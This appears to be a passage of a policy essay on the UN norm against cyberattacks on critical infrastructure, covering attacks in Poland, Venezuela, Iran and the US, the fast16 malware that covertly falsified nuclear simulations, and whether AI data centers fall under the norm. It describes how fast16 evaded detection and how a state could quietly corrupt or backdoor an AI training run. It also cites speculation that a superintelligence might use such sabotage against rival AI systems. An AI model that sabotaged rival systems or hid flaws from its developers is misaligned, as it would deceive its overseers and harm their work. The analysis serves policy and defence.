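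In June 2019 The New York Times reported that the United States had done something similar, placing potentially crippling malware inside Russia's power grid, partly as a warning. Trump called the report untrue. Interface cites both the implants and the break-ins in the United States as examples of irresponsible pre-positioning, and says the implants were ready for use if Russia interfered in elections. Reports like this gave force to China's question at the UN in 2025 about America's own pre-positioning.

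### More precise warning signs

In its study, Interface tried to replace the UN's broad language with signs that operators and governments can recognize. The study drew on a working group of 38 practitioners and researchers and focused on Chinese operations. Interface criticized the infrastructure norm partly because national definitions leave strange gaps. German law, for example, counts only some hospitals as critical infrastructure, so disabling a small one might not violate the norm even if patients died.

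The study proposes seven "red flags", any of which should prompt a firm response:

- physical injury or death
- widespread psychological harm
- interference in domestic politics
- physical disruption or destruction
- pre-positioning for civilian disruption
- preparing the battlefield, for example by getting into air defense systems
- lack or loss of control over an operation

To recognize pre-positioning, defenders should look at the kind of target and the tools used. Malware that is built for industrial equipment or has room for a data-wiping module suggests that the intruder plans to disrupt something. Long-term access is itself a danger because criminals or another state may find the same way in.

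These signs are clearer than the norm's text, but Volt Typhoon might show few of the technical ones, because the group mostly used ordinary administrative tools already on its victims' computers, which leaves little malware to examine. The study also suggests that a state that discovers malware designed for industrial sabotage may be allowed to disable the attacker's systems first. If both sides have hidden access to each other's grids, such a rule could give each a reason to strike.

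### Poland's energy system

On December 29, 2025, in freezing weather, hackers attacked at least 30 wind and solar farms in Poland, a manufacturing company, and a large power plant that also heats the homes of nearly half a million customers. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, the country's national cyber incident response team, compares the attacks to arson because their only purpose was destruction.

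The wind and solar farms were easy targets because each had an internet-facing login without two-factor authentication, and much of the equipment behind it still had its factory passwords. The attackers loaded corrupted software onto the controllers that connect the farms to the grid operator, which made many of the controllers restart endlessly. The operator lost contact with the farms, but they kept producing electricity. According to CERT Polska, the grid would have stayed stable even if all 30 farms had stopped.

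At the large heating plant, the attackers tried to erase the data on computers across the network. Security software detected and blocked the wiper. In January the Polish government's *Poland stops cyberattacks on energy infrastructure* (2026) announced that there had been no blackout "or other negative consequences".

In August 2026, CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* described an attack on a smaller plant that heats the homes of 50,000 people. The attackers got in through a private mobile network and shut down a steam turbine and a water treatment system. The operators reacted quickly, and nobody lost heating.

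Investigators at first disagreed about the culprit. The security company ESET blamed Sandworm, while CERT Polska blamed a group with links to Center 16 of the FSB, Russia's domestic security service, as The Hacker News (2026) reported. On July 13, 2026, Britain and the EU formally accused Center 16. Russia would be responsible in either case, because Sandworm and Center 16 both belong to the Russian state. The UK government's *UK and EU strike Russian cyber networks with new sanctions* warned that 500,000 people could have lost electricity, but CERT Polska had written about heat, so British ministers got this detail wrong or at least simplified it.

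This time governments did cite UN norms:

- The EU's *Cyber / Russia* statement called on Russia to follow the UN framework and its norms.
- NATO said that Russia's activities "disregard agreed international norms", in a text reprinted in HSToday's *NATO’s North Atlantic Council Condems Russia’s Malicious Cyber Activities*.
- The Polish government's *Statement on Russian malicious activities in cyberspace* (2026) also alleged violations of international law, but did not specify which rule Russia had broken.

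The EU (2026) came closest to invoking the infrastructure norm. A week after the accusation, it told the new UN forum that using proxies was contrary to the norm "not to target the critical infrastructure of others", and then discussed Russia. This paraphrase is much broader than the norm's text because it omits the legal condition and the requirement of damage. It would therefore cover Volt Typhoon and the reported American implants. If governments keep describing the norm this way, others may gradually come to expect it to cover more, though an accused country can still cite the original text.

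The EU imposed sanctions on nine individuals and four organizations, and Britain on 24 individuals and organizations. *Exposing Russia's malicious cyber ecosystem* (2026), from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), describes the EU's package as its largest set of cyber sanctions and the first it adopted in parallel with Britain. But the lists included GRU officers, cybercriminals and, in Britain's case, people behind a media company that spreads false stories about Ukraine. OCCRP's *Spies, Malware, and Blackouts* notes that the EU did not add Center 16 itself. Center 16, which the EU and Britain accused of attacking Poland, therefore faced mainly publicity.

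Western governments condemned the attack on Poland within seven months, even though the attackers chose their targets, the malware didn't spread to other countries, and the damage was small. Loss of control therefore can't be the only thing they object to, which NotPetya had left unclear. But Poland is a member of the EU and NATO, and Ukraine in 2015 was in neither, so who the victim is seems to matter at least as much as the target or the method.

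### Caracas and the war with Iran

On January 3, 2026, American forces raided Caracas and captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Trump said afterwards that the city's lights had gone out "due to a certain expertise that we have". General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that Cyber Command had helped clear the way. Former officials told Axios that the blackout looked like a military cyber operation (*Maduro raid had telltale signs of a cyber-enabled blackout*, 2026).

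The physical evidence suggests a simpler cause than hacking. Videos and photographs show bullet holes, fires and wrecked equipment at at least three substations, and experts who examined them for CyberScoop's *The Caracas operation suggests cyber was part of the plan* thought this damage alone could explain the outages. Airwars (2026), which monitors harm to civilians, identified the exact locations of two of the substations. A Venezuelan engineer told CyberScoop that only a few areas had lost power, some for a couple of hours, which is longer than one would expect from a purely digital attack. Neither the Pentagon nor Cyber Command had confirmed that hackers caused the outage. Venezuela's government blamed missiles, which the norm doesn't cover.

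If hackers did switch off part of the grid, the United States may well have breached the norm. The outage would have impaired a public service, and many international lawyers considered the raid itself illegal. Governments caught in such an operation usually deny it or try to justify it, but Trump boasted about it. Lawfare called this claim of credit unprecedented and saw the same openness in the war against Iran that began on February 28. In Nextgov's *How Cyber Command contributed to Operation Epic Fury against Iran* (2026), Caine says Cyber Command was among the "first movers" in that war and helped disrupt communications and sensor networks. To the extent that these networks served Iran's military, they were ordinary wartime targets.

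Iran's own operations are closer to what the norm describes. Since at least March 2026, hackers with ties to Iran have disrupted industrial controllers at American water, energy and local government facilities, according to *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), by the FBI and six other US agencies. The hackers copied the controllers' programs, changed them and falsified the readings on operators' screens, much as Stuxnet had done. Some of their changes disabled alarms and emergency shutdowns. In a few cases the attacks disrupted the victims' operations and cost them money.

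In late July, an attack affected more than 30 water systems in Minnesota (CBS News, *U.S. investigating whether Iran was behind cyberattack on Minnesota water systems*). Officials thought Iran was probably responsible and saw no sign that any water was unsafe to drink (SEJ, *US Sees Iran Likely Behind Cyberattack on 30+ Minnesota Water Systems*, 2026). In CSIS's *The Cyberattacks on the U.S Water Sector and the Iran Question*, Nikita Shah counted at least 12 states and 100 municipalities in the wider campaign. She credits Minnesota and other states with preventing worse effects by quickly switching to manual controls and backup supplies.

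The US government did not immediately confirm Iran's role. Trump blamed Minnesota's Democratic officials, and Shah suggests he may have wanted to protect negotiations with Iran. She also doubts that Iran's leaders ordered the attacks, because the war had fragmented Iran's government and damaged its communications.

The attacks continued into the autumn. *Iran's hackers are building out an AI arsenal* (Sabin, 2026) reports that hackers disrupted refrigeration at hundreds of French supermarkets in October and hit industrial systems elsewhere in Europe in November. Researchers at the security company Recorded Future think a known Iranian group or an affiliate was probably behind the attacks, but they haven't tied the group's servers to the refrigeration attacks.

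### Does the norm hold anyone back?

Much in the record since 2015 supports the view that the norm is empty. Russia, China and the United States all had experts in the group that wrote it. Russia attacked Ukraine's grid within months, and China and the United States have reportedly kept hidden access to foreign infrastructure. None of the three has faced serious consequences.

Victims' silence may make this worse. In August 2025, hackers broke into the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover and did about $2.5 billion of damage to the British economy. The New York Times later traced the attack to Russia, but the British government said nothing. Leiserson (2026), in *What's in a Norm?*, argues that this silence weakens the norm because Russian hackers will feel safe whether they think Britain can't identify them or think it knows and won't act.

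His argument about silence is convincing, but the case is a weak example of a breach. Nobody has shown that the Russian government ordered or knowingly supported the attack, and Britain doesn't classify carmaking as critical infrastructure. If the government merely tolerated the hackers, the relevant norm is the one against states letting others use their territory for such attacks.

Public accusations give more reason for hope. Western governments took more than four years to blame Russia for the first Ukrainian blackout, but less than eight months for NotPetya and six and a half months for the attack in Poland. They have also moved from vague talk of recklessness to citing UN norms. This is progress, although most of the gain in speed had come by 2018. It shows that victims and their allies use the norms, but not that attackers obey them.

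Large peacetime damage is rare, which is better evidence of restraint. Interface found no cyber operation that anyone had publicly and directly linked to an injury or death. Volt Typhoon is not known to have switched anything off. For a decade, states with the skill to cause long blackouts in rival countries have mostly not done so.

But in some cases the harm was small because the attackers failed. In Poland they meant to destroy equipment and data, but security software and vigilant operators limited the damage. In the American water systems, staff switched to manual control. These cases are not evidence that the norm restrained attackers, since it was the defenders who limited the harm.

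Where states did hold back, they may have had reasons other than the norm. A serious attack on a nuclear-armed state's grid could bring retaliation, including with conventional weapons. Using hidden access usually reveals it, so a state that has spent years getting into a network may prefer to save that access for a war. Hurel adds that cyber operations are hard to scale and control, and that a government already using force can destroy a power station more reliably with a bomb. The count of known attacks is also unreliable, because victims may mistake sabotage for crime or an accident, or keep quiet about it.

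The choice of victims is a rough test of whether the norm or fear of retaliation restrains attackers. The norm should protect weak and strong countries alike, while fear of retaliation should mainly protect countries that can hit back or have powerful allies. Russia has caused blackouts in Ukraine more than once but has not caused one in a NATO country, which fits fear of retaliation better. However, Ukraine has also been at war for most of the period, and the attack on Poland shows that belonging to an alliance does not guarantee protection.

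Iran's behavior suggests something similar. Its hackers had attacked American controllers before the war, but the FBI and its partner agencies think they stepped up their attacks in response to it. Sean Tufts of the security company Claroty told Sabin that they had "taken the gloves off". The political situation changed in February 2026, but the norm stayed the same. Iran's earlier attacks and Russia's attack on Poland both took place outside a declared war between the countries involved, so they are relevant even if states treat the norm as a peacetime rule, as a defender of it could argue.

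The norm could still have had a small effect. Officials may have turned down operations because of it, and the records would be secret. Richard Clarke, a former American counterterrorism chief, said Stuxnet looked as if a team of Washington lawyers had written or governed it, which suggests that legal caution can shape even a covert attack. But the UN didn't recommend the norm until 2015, several years after Stuxnet, so the norm can't explain the designers' caution.

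## The fast16 malware and the sabotage of scientific computing

In April 2026, the security researchers Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade and Vitaly Kamluk disclosed fast16, malware designed to alter the results of engineering simulations. They described it in *fast16* (2026), published by the American security company SentinelOne. Developers compiled the malware in the summer of 2005. The simulation software ran as usual but gave a wrong answer, and the malware broke no machines. Its victims may never have discovered the sabotage, whereas attacks on power grids and water systems leave something for the victim to notice.

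SentinelOne dated fast16 to at least five years before Stuxnet, but that compares the year fast16 was built with the year Stuxnet was discovered. Stuxnet was in development by November 2005, so Kim Zetter treats the two as contemporaries in Zetter Zero Day's *Experts Confirm the Fast16 Malware Was Sabotaging Nuclear Weapons Tests*.

### How fast16 corrupted results

One part of fast16 copied itself between Windows computers on an organization's internal network. It checked each computer for 18 security products and stayed away if it found one. Unlike the later versions of Stuxnet, it was built not to leave the network.

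The other part was a driver, a component that runs deep inside the operating system. When a computer loaded a program, the driver compared the program's code with a list of 101 patterns. If it recognized a simulation program the attackers had targeted, it changed some of that program's instructions in memory. The altered program still calculated correctly most of the time and gave false results only under conditions the attackers had chosen.

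An engineer who gets a strange result will often rerun the calculation on another computer. SentinelOne says that a check on a separate system would have foiled the sabotage, and this explains why the malware spread. Once it had infected every computer on the site, they all gave the same wrong answer, so rerunning the calculation would have made the engineers more confident in that answer.

### Simulations of nuclear detonations

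At first nobody knew exactly which programs fast16 altered. Guerrero-Saade and Kamluk searched a large collection of software from the period and found fewer than ten files that matched two or more of the patterns. Their best candidates were LS-DYNA, an American program used for crash tests; PKPM, a Chinese program for designing buildings; and MOHID, which models water systems.

In May 2026, Symantec's *Fast16* confirmed LS-DYNA as a target and identified a second, a similar program called AUTODYN. Both have many civilian uses, but the malware interfered only in full-scale simulations of high explosives. It did so only once the simulated material was denser than uranium can become outside an imploding bomb. Symantec concluded that the attackers were targeting simulations of nuclear detonations.

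The malware contained separate changes for as many as ten versions of the software. The attackers apparently added these changes over several years, and at one point they targeted an older version after a newer one. Symantec suggests that the engineers had noticed an anomaly, blamed the new release and gone back to the old one, which the attackers then targeted too. If so, the attackers must have had a continuing source of information about what was on the engineers' computers.

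It is less clear what the engineers were supposed to believe. In Zetter's account, the false data showed too little pressure in the uranium core, making a working design look like a failure. Symantec leaves open the possibility that the data instead made a failed design look like a success. In Symantec's test, the altered simulation showed the uranium more compressed than it should have been.

The malware lowered some values gradually, in some cases to a small fraction of the correct figure. David Albright, the physicist who heads the Institute for Science and International Security, thinks engineers would not have found a reduction of 1 to 5 percent unusual. But the malware changed individual outputs without changing related ones, so Symantec thinks an expert might have noticed that the numbers were inconsistent.

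### Who built it, and against whom

The evidence for American involvement comes mainly from a leak. In 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools stolen from the US National Security Agency (NSA). One file listed drivers that NSA operators might find on a computer they had hacked, to help them avoid interfering with friendly operations or running into rival ones. The entry for fast16 read "Nothing to see here – carry on".

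The NSA therefore knew about fast16 and did not want its operators to worry about it. This fits an American or allied program well but doesn't prove there was one, because an agency can recognize malware it didn't write. The code also contains version labels in a style typical of older Unix systems. SentinelOne associates this style with long-serving engineers in government or military work, but many countries employ such engineers.

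Commentators have drawn conclusions of very different strength from this:

- Symantec names neither an author nor a target country.
- Reversemode's *Inside Fast16's Physics Sabotage Engine* (2026), a separate technical analysis, calls state authorship plausible.
- SecurityWeek's *Pre-Stuxnet Sabotage Malware ‘Fast16’ Linked to US-Iran Cyber Tensions* reports that the United States "may have" developed it.
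- Schneier on Security's *Fast16 Malware* (2026) considers it "probably US in origin".
- The Russian trade press went furthest. The headline of CNews' *Один из самых старых вредоносов АНБ США искажал результаты ядерных симуляций* (2026) presents fast16 as NSA malware without qualification.

The stronger claims don't seem to rest on any new evidence about who wrote the code. The United States or one of its allies is the most likely author, but no government has confirmed this.

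The case for an Iranian target is also circumstantial. Albright told Zetter Zero Day that the timing, the access the attackers needed and the focus on uranium all point to Iran, though he could not exclude North Korea or possibly Syria. Academic publications show that people in Iran used both simulation programs at the time. Albright's institute advised Symantec on its analysis, so his assessment and Symantec's are not fully independent.

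One difficulty is that US intelligence concluded in 2007 that Iran had halted its weapons work in 2003, two years before the date on the malware. Israeli and German agencies thought Iran had resumed the work in 2005. Albright believes it continued on a much smaller scale, with computer simulations and no physical tests. If he is right, the simulations were unusually important to the program and a good target for sabotage. The Institute for Science and International Security (2024) has also found many Iranian studies that probably violate the 2015 nuclear deal's ban on simulating nuclear explosive devices, but they are too recent to show what Iran was doing in 2005.

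Nobody knows what effect fast16 had. The entry in the NSA's list and the support for so many software versions suggest that the attackers used it, but none of the published analyses identifies an infected laboratory. Albright thinks it could have been "very disruptive", wasting time and money and lowering morale, but he doubts that faulty calculations ever reached real equipment. Iran's weapons program already suffered from design problems and gaps in scientific knowledge, so even its own records might not show which failures the malware caused.

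### The resemblance to sabotaging an AI training run

Unlike Stuxnet, which broke centrifuges, fast16 would have left only a wrong result that puzzled engineers. Sabotage of an AI training run could look much the same. Few engineers in 2005 would have suspected their computers. AI developers today know about such attacks but may still blame their own work first.

In the AI research newsletter *Import AI 457*, Clark speculated that a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, might use something like fast16 to keep rival systems from being built.

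The same issue has a more ordinary example of how a training run can go wrong unnoticed. The company Tilde Research found that Muon, an optimizer (the algorithm that adjusts a model's weights during training), could permanently disable many of the model's neurons, the small units that do its calculations. By the 500th step of a run, more than a quarter of the neurons were effectively dead, but training continued.

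Tilde then trained a model of 1.1 billion parameters with a corrected optimizer. The final loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text, was 2.26 instead of 2.31, an improvement of about 2 percent. Yet the model scored 10 points higher on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. The experiment was small and the optimizer's original flaw was accidental, but a saboteur who caused a similar flaw could do considerable harm while the loss still looked normal. The developers might conclude that their method was not very good.

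The exam result also shows a limit of the comparison with fast16. If Albright is right, the weapons engineers had no real explosions to compare with their simulations. AI developers can test the model itself. They usually monitor the loss throughout training, save intermediate copies of the model and test it on many tasks, so a large drop in ability should become obvious even if the cause takes weeks to find. Tests are less useful for detecting a model that is slightly worse than it should have been, because the developer has no undamaged copy for comparison. They can also miss a backdoor.

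The software is also harder to target. Fast16 recognized particular releases of commercial programs, but leading AI developers write much of their own training code and change it often. Training also tolerates many small random errors, so a saboteur would need to introduce errors that consistently push the model in a harmful direction.

AI developers are worse off in one respect, because repeating a large training run on a separate system could cost as much as the original run. They can repeat short stretches of it instead, which should reveal a consistent error unless the attacker has also compromised the second system.

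### The reaction to the disclosure

No government appears to have commented publicly on fast16. The silence of the United States and Israel is unsurprising after Stuxnet. Iran's silence is more notable because it had complained about sabotage of its nuclear program before. But a protest over fast16 would have raised the question of who in Iran was simulating nuclear detonations. The disclosure also came during open conflict with the United States and Israel, when Iran had much more recent attacks to protest.

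China's government often protests against suspected American operations. In October 2025 it accused the NSA of attacking its national time center (Associated Press, *China accuses U.S. National Security Agency of using ‘special cyberattack weapons’*, 2025). It has also reacted to plans it knew about only from the press. In *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson’s Remarks on the U.S. Using AI to Empower Cyberattacks* (2026), the Ministry of Foreign Affairs answered a question about reported American talks with AI companies on probing Chinese power grids. Perhaps fast16 drew no such protest because nobody had shown that it was used against China.

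The Chinese security company Antiy responded within days. Its *A “Psychological Warfare” to Show Off Cyber Capabilities* calls fast16 an American military operation against another country's critical infrastructure, and criticizes SentinelOne for not assessing it under international law. The argument relies on US military doctrine, which counts manipulating data as an attack and treats intelligence gathering separately. That distinction is a good reason not to call fast16 espionage, but it doesn't show who built it or which rule of international law it broke.

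Antiy also argues that the disclosure was meant to intimidate Iran and other adversaries, because it came when negotiations were close to collapse. It points to SentinelOne's contracts and personal ties with the US government but offers no direct evidence that officials influenced the timing. Zetter's account suggests a simpler explanation, that Guerrero-Saade found the malware in 2019 but could not work out what it did until he and Kamluk turned to AI years later. Antiy also has a quarrel with SentinelOne, one of whose researchers had suggested that Antiy's terminology served Chinese state media.

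Because PKPM was among the early candidates, Antiy warned that such malware could lead engineers to design bridges and dams that later collapse. Symantec's later findings make a nuclear weapons program a much more likely target. But Antiy also pointed out that if a structure fails years later, investigators will first suspect the designers, the materials or the builders, and any corrupted calculation would misdirect blame in the same way.

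### A norm against damage that nobody notices

Fast16 could not have breached the infrastructure norm, which came ten years later. Even today, the norm's wording would fit a similar operation badly. A false result may not count as damage, which the UN experts left undefined. A simulator that gives wrong answers is impaired, but a weapons laboratory provides no service to the public. A government is also unlikely to have told others that it considers a secret laboratory critical.

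States could close part of this gap by agreeing not to corrupt the results of one another's scientific computing. Such an agreement would describe the harm more accurately, but a victim government would still have to discover the attack before it could ask for help, accuse anyone or impose sanctions. Discovering it two decades later doesn't help much. By 2026 countermeasures probably had nothing left to stop, since the fast16 driver doesn't run on Windows 7 or later. The victim could demand compensation but would struggle to say how much it had lost.

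A norm might still influence the officials who approve such operations, because they know about the sabotage even if the victim does not. The chance of exposure probably matters more to them, and it took a long time for anyone to expose fast16. Someone uploaded a copy to VirusTotal, a service that checks suspicious files, in 2016 or 2017. When SentinelOne published its analysis in 2026, almost none of the service's antivirus engines flagged the file.

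AI could shorten such delays. SentinelOne has since turned the fast16 investigation into a test of whether AI models can do the whole analysis on their own. If they can, governments will have to expect researchers to search old malware collections and expose more operations. Researchers can only find malware this way if someone has kept a copy, and a careful attacker may not leave one.

Hidden sabotage also makes false suspicions more likely. Zetter writes that after the discovery of Stuxnet, Iranian engineers had reason to suspect sabotage whenever something malfunctioned, and that the news about fast16 could have the same effect. An AI developer with a disappointing model might likewise blame a foreign rival, which would find it hard to prove its innocence. Detailed records of the training run and spot checks on separate machines would help settle such a dispute, but the developer would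 need to set them up before anything went wrong.

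## Whether the norm covers AI data centers

A state that used malware to shut down a data center that hospitals and banks depend on would very likely breach the infrastructure norm. The case for a breach is much weaker if the state secretly corrupted an AI model during training, because governments disagree about whether that is unlawful and a center that only trains models doesn't yet serve the public. Some governments already treat data centers as critical infrastructure, but this satisfies only one of the norm's conditions.

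### The case for using the norm as a shield

The 2021 UN guidance lets each state decide which of its infrastructure is critical, without needing other states' agreement. A government worried about its AI data centers could therefore publicly add them to its list, and an attacker could then no longer claim not to know that the government considered them critical.

Such a listing would be easy to defend, because public services increasingly rely on AI. *Securing the Stack* (2026), by the American Security Project, a Washington think tank, counts more than 440 "high-impact" uses of AI in the American public sector, where the AI's output is the main basis for decisions with significant effects on citizens or national security. About 60 percent of the operators of American critical infrastructure have also adopted AI. The nonprofit Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that all these users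 depend on a handful of models, so a single attack could disrupt several sectors at once (Johnson, *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector*, 2026).

An attack on a data center can also spread to infrastructure that every government considers critical. Hackers could make a center's power demand jump or drop by more than 100 megawatts by manipulating how it schedules its work, and the American Security Project warns that this could cause failures across the surrounding grid. Large centers also often rely on municipal water systems for cooling. A state that disabled a town's waterworks to overheat a nearby data center would be attacking a public service, whether or not the norm covers the data center.

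On a strict reading, the norm covers intentional damage even if no public service is disrupted. Malware that ruined the chips in an AI training center could therefore breach it even if the center had no outside users, provided the attack was unlawful and the host state considered the center critical.

One limit is that a state can designate infrastructure as critical only within its own jurisdiction. Ukraine moved critical government and banking systems to data centers abroad in 2022, according to *Data centre warfare* (2026) by DIESL, a European research group on digital economic security. The host countries decide whether those centers count as critical. Likewise, if a country's hospitals use an AI model that runs on foreign servers, the country hosting the servers decides whether they count as critical.

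### What governments have designated

Britain has the clearest designation. The government made data centers part of the country's critical national infrastructure in September 2024, according to *Data centres*, a House of Commons Library briefing (Clark, 2026). The briefing describes AI data centers as one of four types, but the designation is for data centers in general. Britain's AI strategy calls AI computing facilities "critical strategic assets", but this is a policy statement, not a designation.

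The EU's 2022 cybersecurity directive, NIS2, lists data center service providers under one of its sectors of high criticality. Its preamble excludes data centers that a company runs for its own purposes. A developer that trains models only in its own data center might therefore not count as a data center service provider.

The United States recognizes 16 critical infrastructure sectors, and data centers are not one of them. The American Security Project says that data centers have no designation of their own and fall under several existing sectors. New America, another Washington think tank, writes that a 2024 presidential memorandum designated data centers as critical. The first account is more accurate, because the memorandum kept the same 16 sectors.

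An executive order of June 2026 doesn't seem to have changed this. Kurosaki reads it as telling agencies to defend AI systems as critical national infrastructure. *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (Pompilio, 2026) describes the order's purpose more generally as promoting AI innovation and security in cooperation with private companies. In August there were still 16 critical infrastructure sectors, and advocates were still asking for a new one.

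China's 2016 Cybersecurity Law required data centers to protect themselves against domestic and foreign threats, according to New America. Its 2021 regulations on critical information infrastructure cover sectors such as energy, finance and public communications, as well as other systems whose failure would seriously endanger national security or the public. A large AI data center could qualify, but the regulations don't mention them.

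None of the four names AI data centers as a category of critical infrastructure, but two American proposals would. The American Security Project wants to make them the 17th sector. Americans for Responsible Innovation wants a broader AI sector that also includes models, their weights and the systems developers use to evaluate them. The broader version fits sabotaged training better, since the attacker spoils the weights.

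Matt Hayden, a former assistant secretary of homeland security, told Johnson that he expects frontier models to count as critical infrastructure one day, perhaps within an existing sector. But the space and cloud computing industries have asked for the same status, and he predicted that government agencies would fight over who would be in charge of AI security. The United States designates infrastructure as critical mainly for domestic purposes, such as giving companies free security software and help after an incident, and telling foreign governments what not to attack is at most a side effect.

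### Two attacks compared

Suppose States A and B are at peace, and State B has publicly listed all its data centers as critical infrastructure. State A breaks into the network of an AI company in State B and alters its training software, so that the new model has a hidden flaw. The company's data center only trains models, and no equipment is damaged. In a second operation, State A shuts down a different data center for a day, again without damaging anything. This center hosts hospital records and bank payments.

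| Condition in the norm | Corrupting the training run | Shutting off the hospital and bank center |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The operation breaks international law | Disputed | Very likely |
| It intentionally damages or impairs something | Intentional, but perhaps not damage | Yes, it impairs the center |
| The target is critical infrastructure | Yes, because State B says so | Yes |
| The target serves the public | Not yet | Yes |

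The shutdown resembles a hypothetical case from the NATO CCDCOE in which a state cuts off power to tens of thousands of households, many of them for days, without breaking anything or hurting anyone. According to the analysis, this is probably not a use of force. It could be a prohibited intervention if the attacker wanted to make the victim state change a policy, such as how its police treat an ethnic minority. Some lawyers would also see a breach of sovereignty, because having to send out generators and emergency crews reduced the government's ability to run its own affairs.

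A day without hospital records and bank payments is arguably more serious. States that follow the *Tallinn Manual* criteria would treat the center's loss of function as a violation of sovereignty. If patients died, the shutdown might even amount to a use of force. Britain doesn't accept the sovereignty rule, but its attorney general said in a 2022 speech that coercively preventing essential medical services would be a prohibited intervention. State A could still deny that it was coercing anyone, but it would have few other arguments.

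State B has to rely on one of these rules because, in NATO CCDCOE's view, no separate legal rule bans attacks on critical infrastructure. One reason it gives is that such attacks have been common and governments in a position to object have seldom condemned them specifically.

### Would corrupting the training run be unlawful?

Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen, two American law professors, analyzed an American operation against China's AI data that is much like the one against State B's training run. They thought it would probably not be a use of force but might be a prohibited intervention, depending mostly on the attacker's aim. In the Lieber Institute's *Lieber Studies Big Data Volume*, they add that international law doesn't bar the operation as such, because no rule makes digital sabotage or espionage unlawful in itself.

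Corn and Jensen think that who owns the data may affect whether the matter was China's alone to decide, but has little bearing on whether the operation was coercive. They acknowledge that states have provided few, if any, real cases to go by.

They also considered whether China's own conduct could justify the sabotage. They thought China's AI research was extremely unlikely to amount to an armed attack on the United States or an imminent threat of one, so Washington could not claim self-defense. In most cases the research isn't a prohibited intervention either, so the sabotage could not be a countermeasure and would have to be lawful in its own right.

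If Corn and Jensen are right, a carefully designed operation falls outside the norm, because the norm covers only unlawful activity. Even if China listed all its AI data centers as critical infrastructure, it would have no grounds under the norm to object to such an operation.

Their test for coercion depends heavily on the attacker's purpose, which the attacker chooses and can keep secret. The test also works better for a single poisoned dataset than for a long campaign. A state that kept ruining a rival's training runs, so that the rival could never build advanced AI, would arguably be depriving the rival of an important policy choice.

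France and the African Union would disagree, since they consider the break-in itself unlawful. Kurosaki thinks the law is moving toward their view and cites work by the legal scholars Patrick Terry, Russell Buchan and Nicholas Tsagourias. In 2024 Austria applied this view to industrial espionage, so hacking a chip manufacturer could violate sovereignty. Kurosaki asks why hacking a company's AI training systems should be different.

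Other lawyers take positions in between. Chircop, for example, would require more than trivial harm. Kurosaki thinks stolen model weights could meet that test, because the United States put export controls on the weights of advanced models, although it withdrew the controls in May 2025. Corrupted weights could presumably meet it too. A lawyer who requires a loss of functionality could argue that a model with a backdoor is impaired from the moment it is poisoned, though this would be hard to prove.

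Corn and Jensen's conclusion is therefore defensible for a government like Britain's, but many other governments would dispute it. The norm can't settle the disagreement, because whether its legal condition is met depends on who is right.

The United States has a particular interest in whether the norm covers AI data centers because it has so much AI to protect. If China poisoned an American training run, Washington could not easily call that unlawful while keeping its own freedom to do the same. Some recent US policies suggest that it would want to call such an attack unlawful. Pax Silica, an American initiative whose declaration has 24 signatories, is meant to protect sensitive technology from "undue access, influence, or control".

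### Why a training center is the weaker candidate

Even if other governments agreed that the intrusion was unlawful, State B would have to show damage or impairment. State A clearly acted on purpose, but everything in the building still works. The UN experts never said whether altering data counts as damage. Lawyers similarly disagree on whether data is an "object" that the law of armed conflict protects from attack.

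Impairment is easier to argue, since the center has spent weeks producing a model its owner can't trust. But this part of the norm protects the use of infrastructure "to provide services to the public", and a center that only trains models has no public users.

State B could reply that the public will use the finished model. This is a good argument if State A planted a backdoor to disrupt hospitals once they had adopted the model, because the harm would reach a public service, although months later and outside the data center. The argument is much weaker if State A only wanted to make the model less capable. People would then get a somewhat worse product than they otherwise would have, and it would be hard to name a service that State A had impaired.

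Military AI is even further from the norm's wording. In April 2023 Britain hosted a trial in which British, American and Australian drones shared data and the three countries retrained AI models in flight. Kurosaki points out that if an adversary poisoned such a system, Britain would have no clear basis for calling the intrusion a violation of its sovereignty. Britain would also have little ground for complaint under the norm, because the drones provide no service to the public.

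The Modern War Institute, at the US military academy at West Point, notes that operators are refitting conventional data centers to run a mix of ordinary and AI chips. If State A shut down a center that also held hospital records, State B would have a strong complaint, which gives a training cluster in that building some protection from a shutdown. The cluster would have no such protection if State A secretly altered only the training software, because the other customers' services would continue as normal.

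A saboteur who wants to avoid breaching the norm therefore has a reason to attack the model rather than the equipment. Attacking the cooling or power controls could ruin the chips, which counts as damage under any interpretation and would probably be a use of force. Corrupting the model could undo months of the owner's work without clearly breaching the norm or international law.

### The strikes on data centers in 2026

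The best-known attacks on data centers in 2026 were drone strikes. The norm doesn't apply to them because it covers only attacks by digital means, but the strikes show how governments at war regard these sites.

On March 1, the day after the United States and Israel attacked Iran, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates. A third, in Bahrain, was damaged, apparently by a drone or debris that fell nearby. UNIDIR's *Clouds of war* (2026) calls this the first documented case of a military deliberately targeting commercial data centers.

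The strikes caused fires and power cuts, and water from the fire-suppression systems did further damage. People in the Emirates lost access to banking and food-delivery apps. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk* reports that in September Amazon gave up on restoring data held only at two of the facilities. Most customers had already recovered by using backups or copying what was still accessible.

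Iranian state television said the Revolutionary Guards had attacked the centers to identify their role in supporting the enemy's military and intelligence activities. Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* objects that an attacker must establish that a target is military before striking it. No public evidence shows that any country's armed forces were using these centers, although the US military buys cloud services from Amazon.

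About a month later, another attack damaged an Oracle data center in Dubai. Iran then declared 18 technology companies legitimate military targets. It also threatened a $30 billion AI data center that is part of the Stargate project in the Emirates, but did not carry out the threat. In October, Iran's security chief warned that data centers would be targets again if the fighting resumed.

By then Russia and Ukraine were attacking each other's data centers. YAC News' *Drone strikes hit three Yandex data centres in four days* (2026) reports that Russia first struck data centers belonging to eight Ukrainian companies. Ukraine responded with drone strikes on three of the Russian internet company Yandex's six large data centers. One of the three, at Sasovo, caught fire overnight on October 8 and shut down completely for a time. Nobody was injured, according to Meduza's *Ukraine hit a data center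 operated by the Russian tech giant Yandex*.

The strikes disrupted more than 80 services. DIESL lists taxi apps, digital wallets, airport websites and glucose monitors among the things that stopped working properly. Organizations in Central Asia, Belarus and Moldova also appear to rely on Yandex for email and other basic internet services. These effects are good evidence that data centers serve the public, and some of the people affected lived outside the countries at war.

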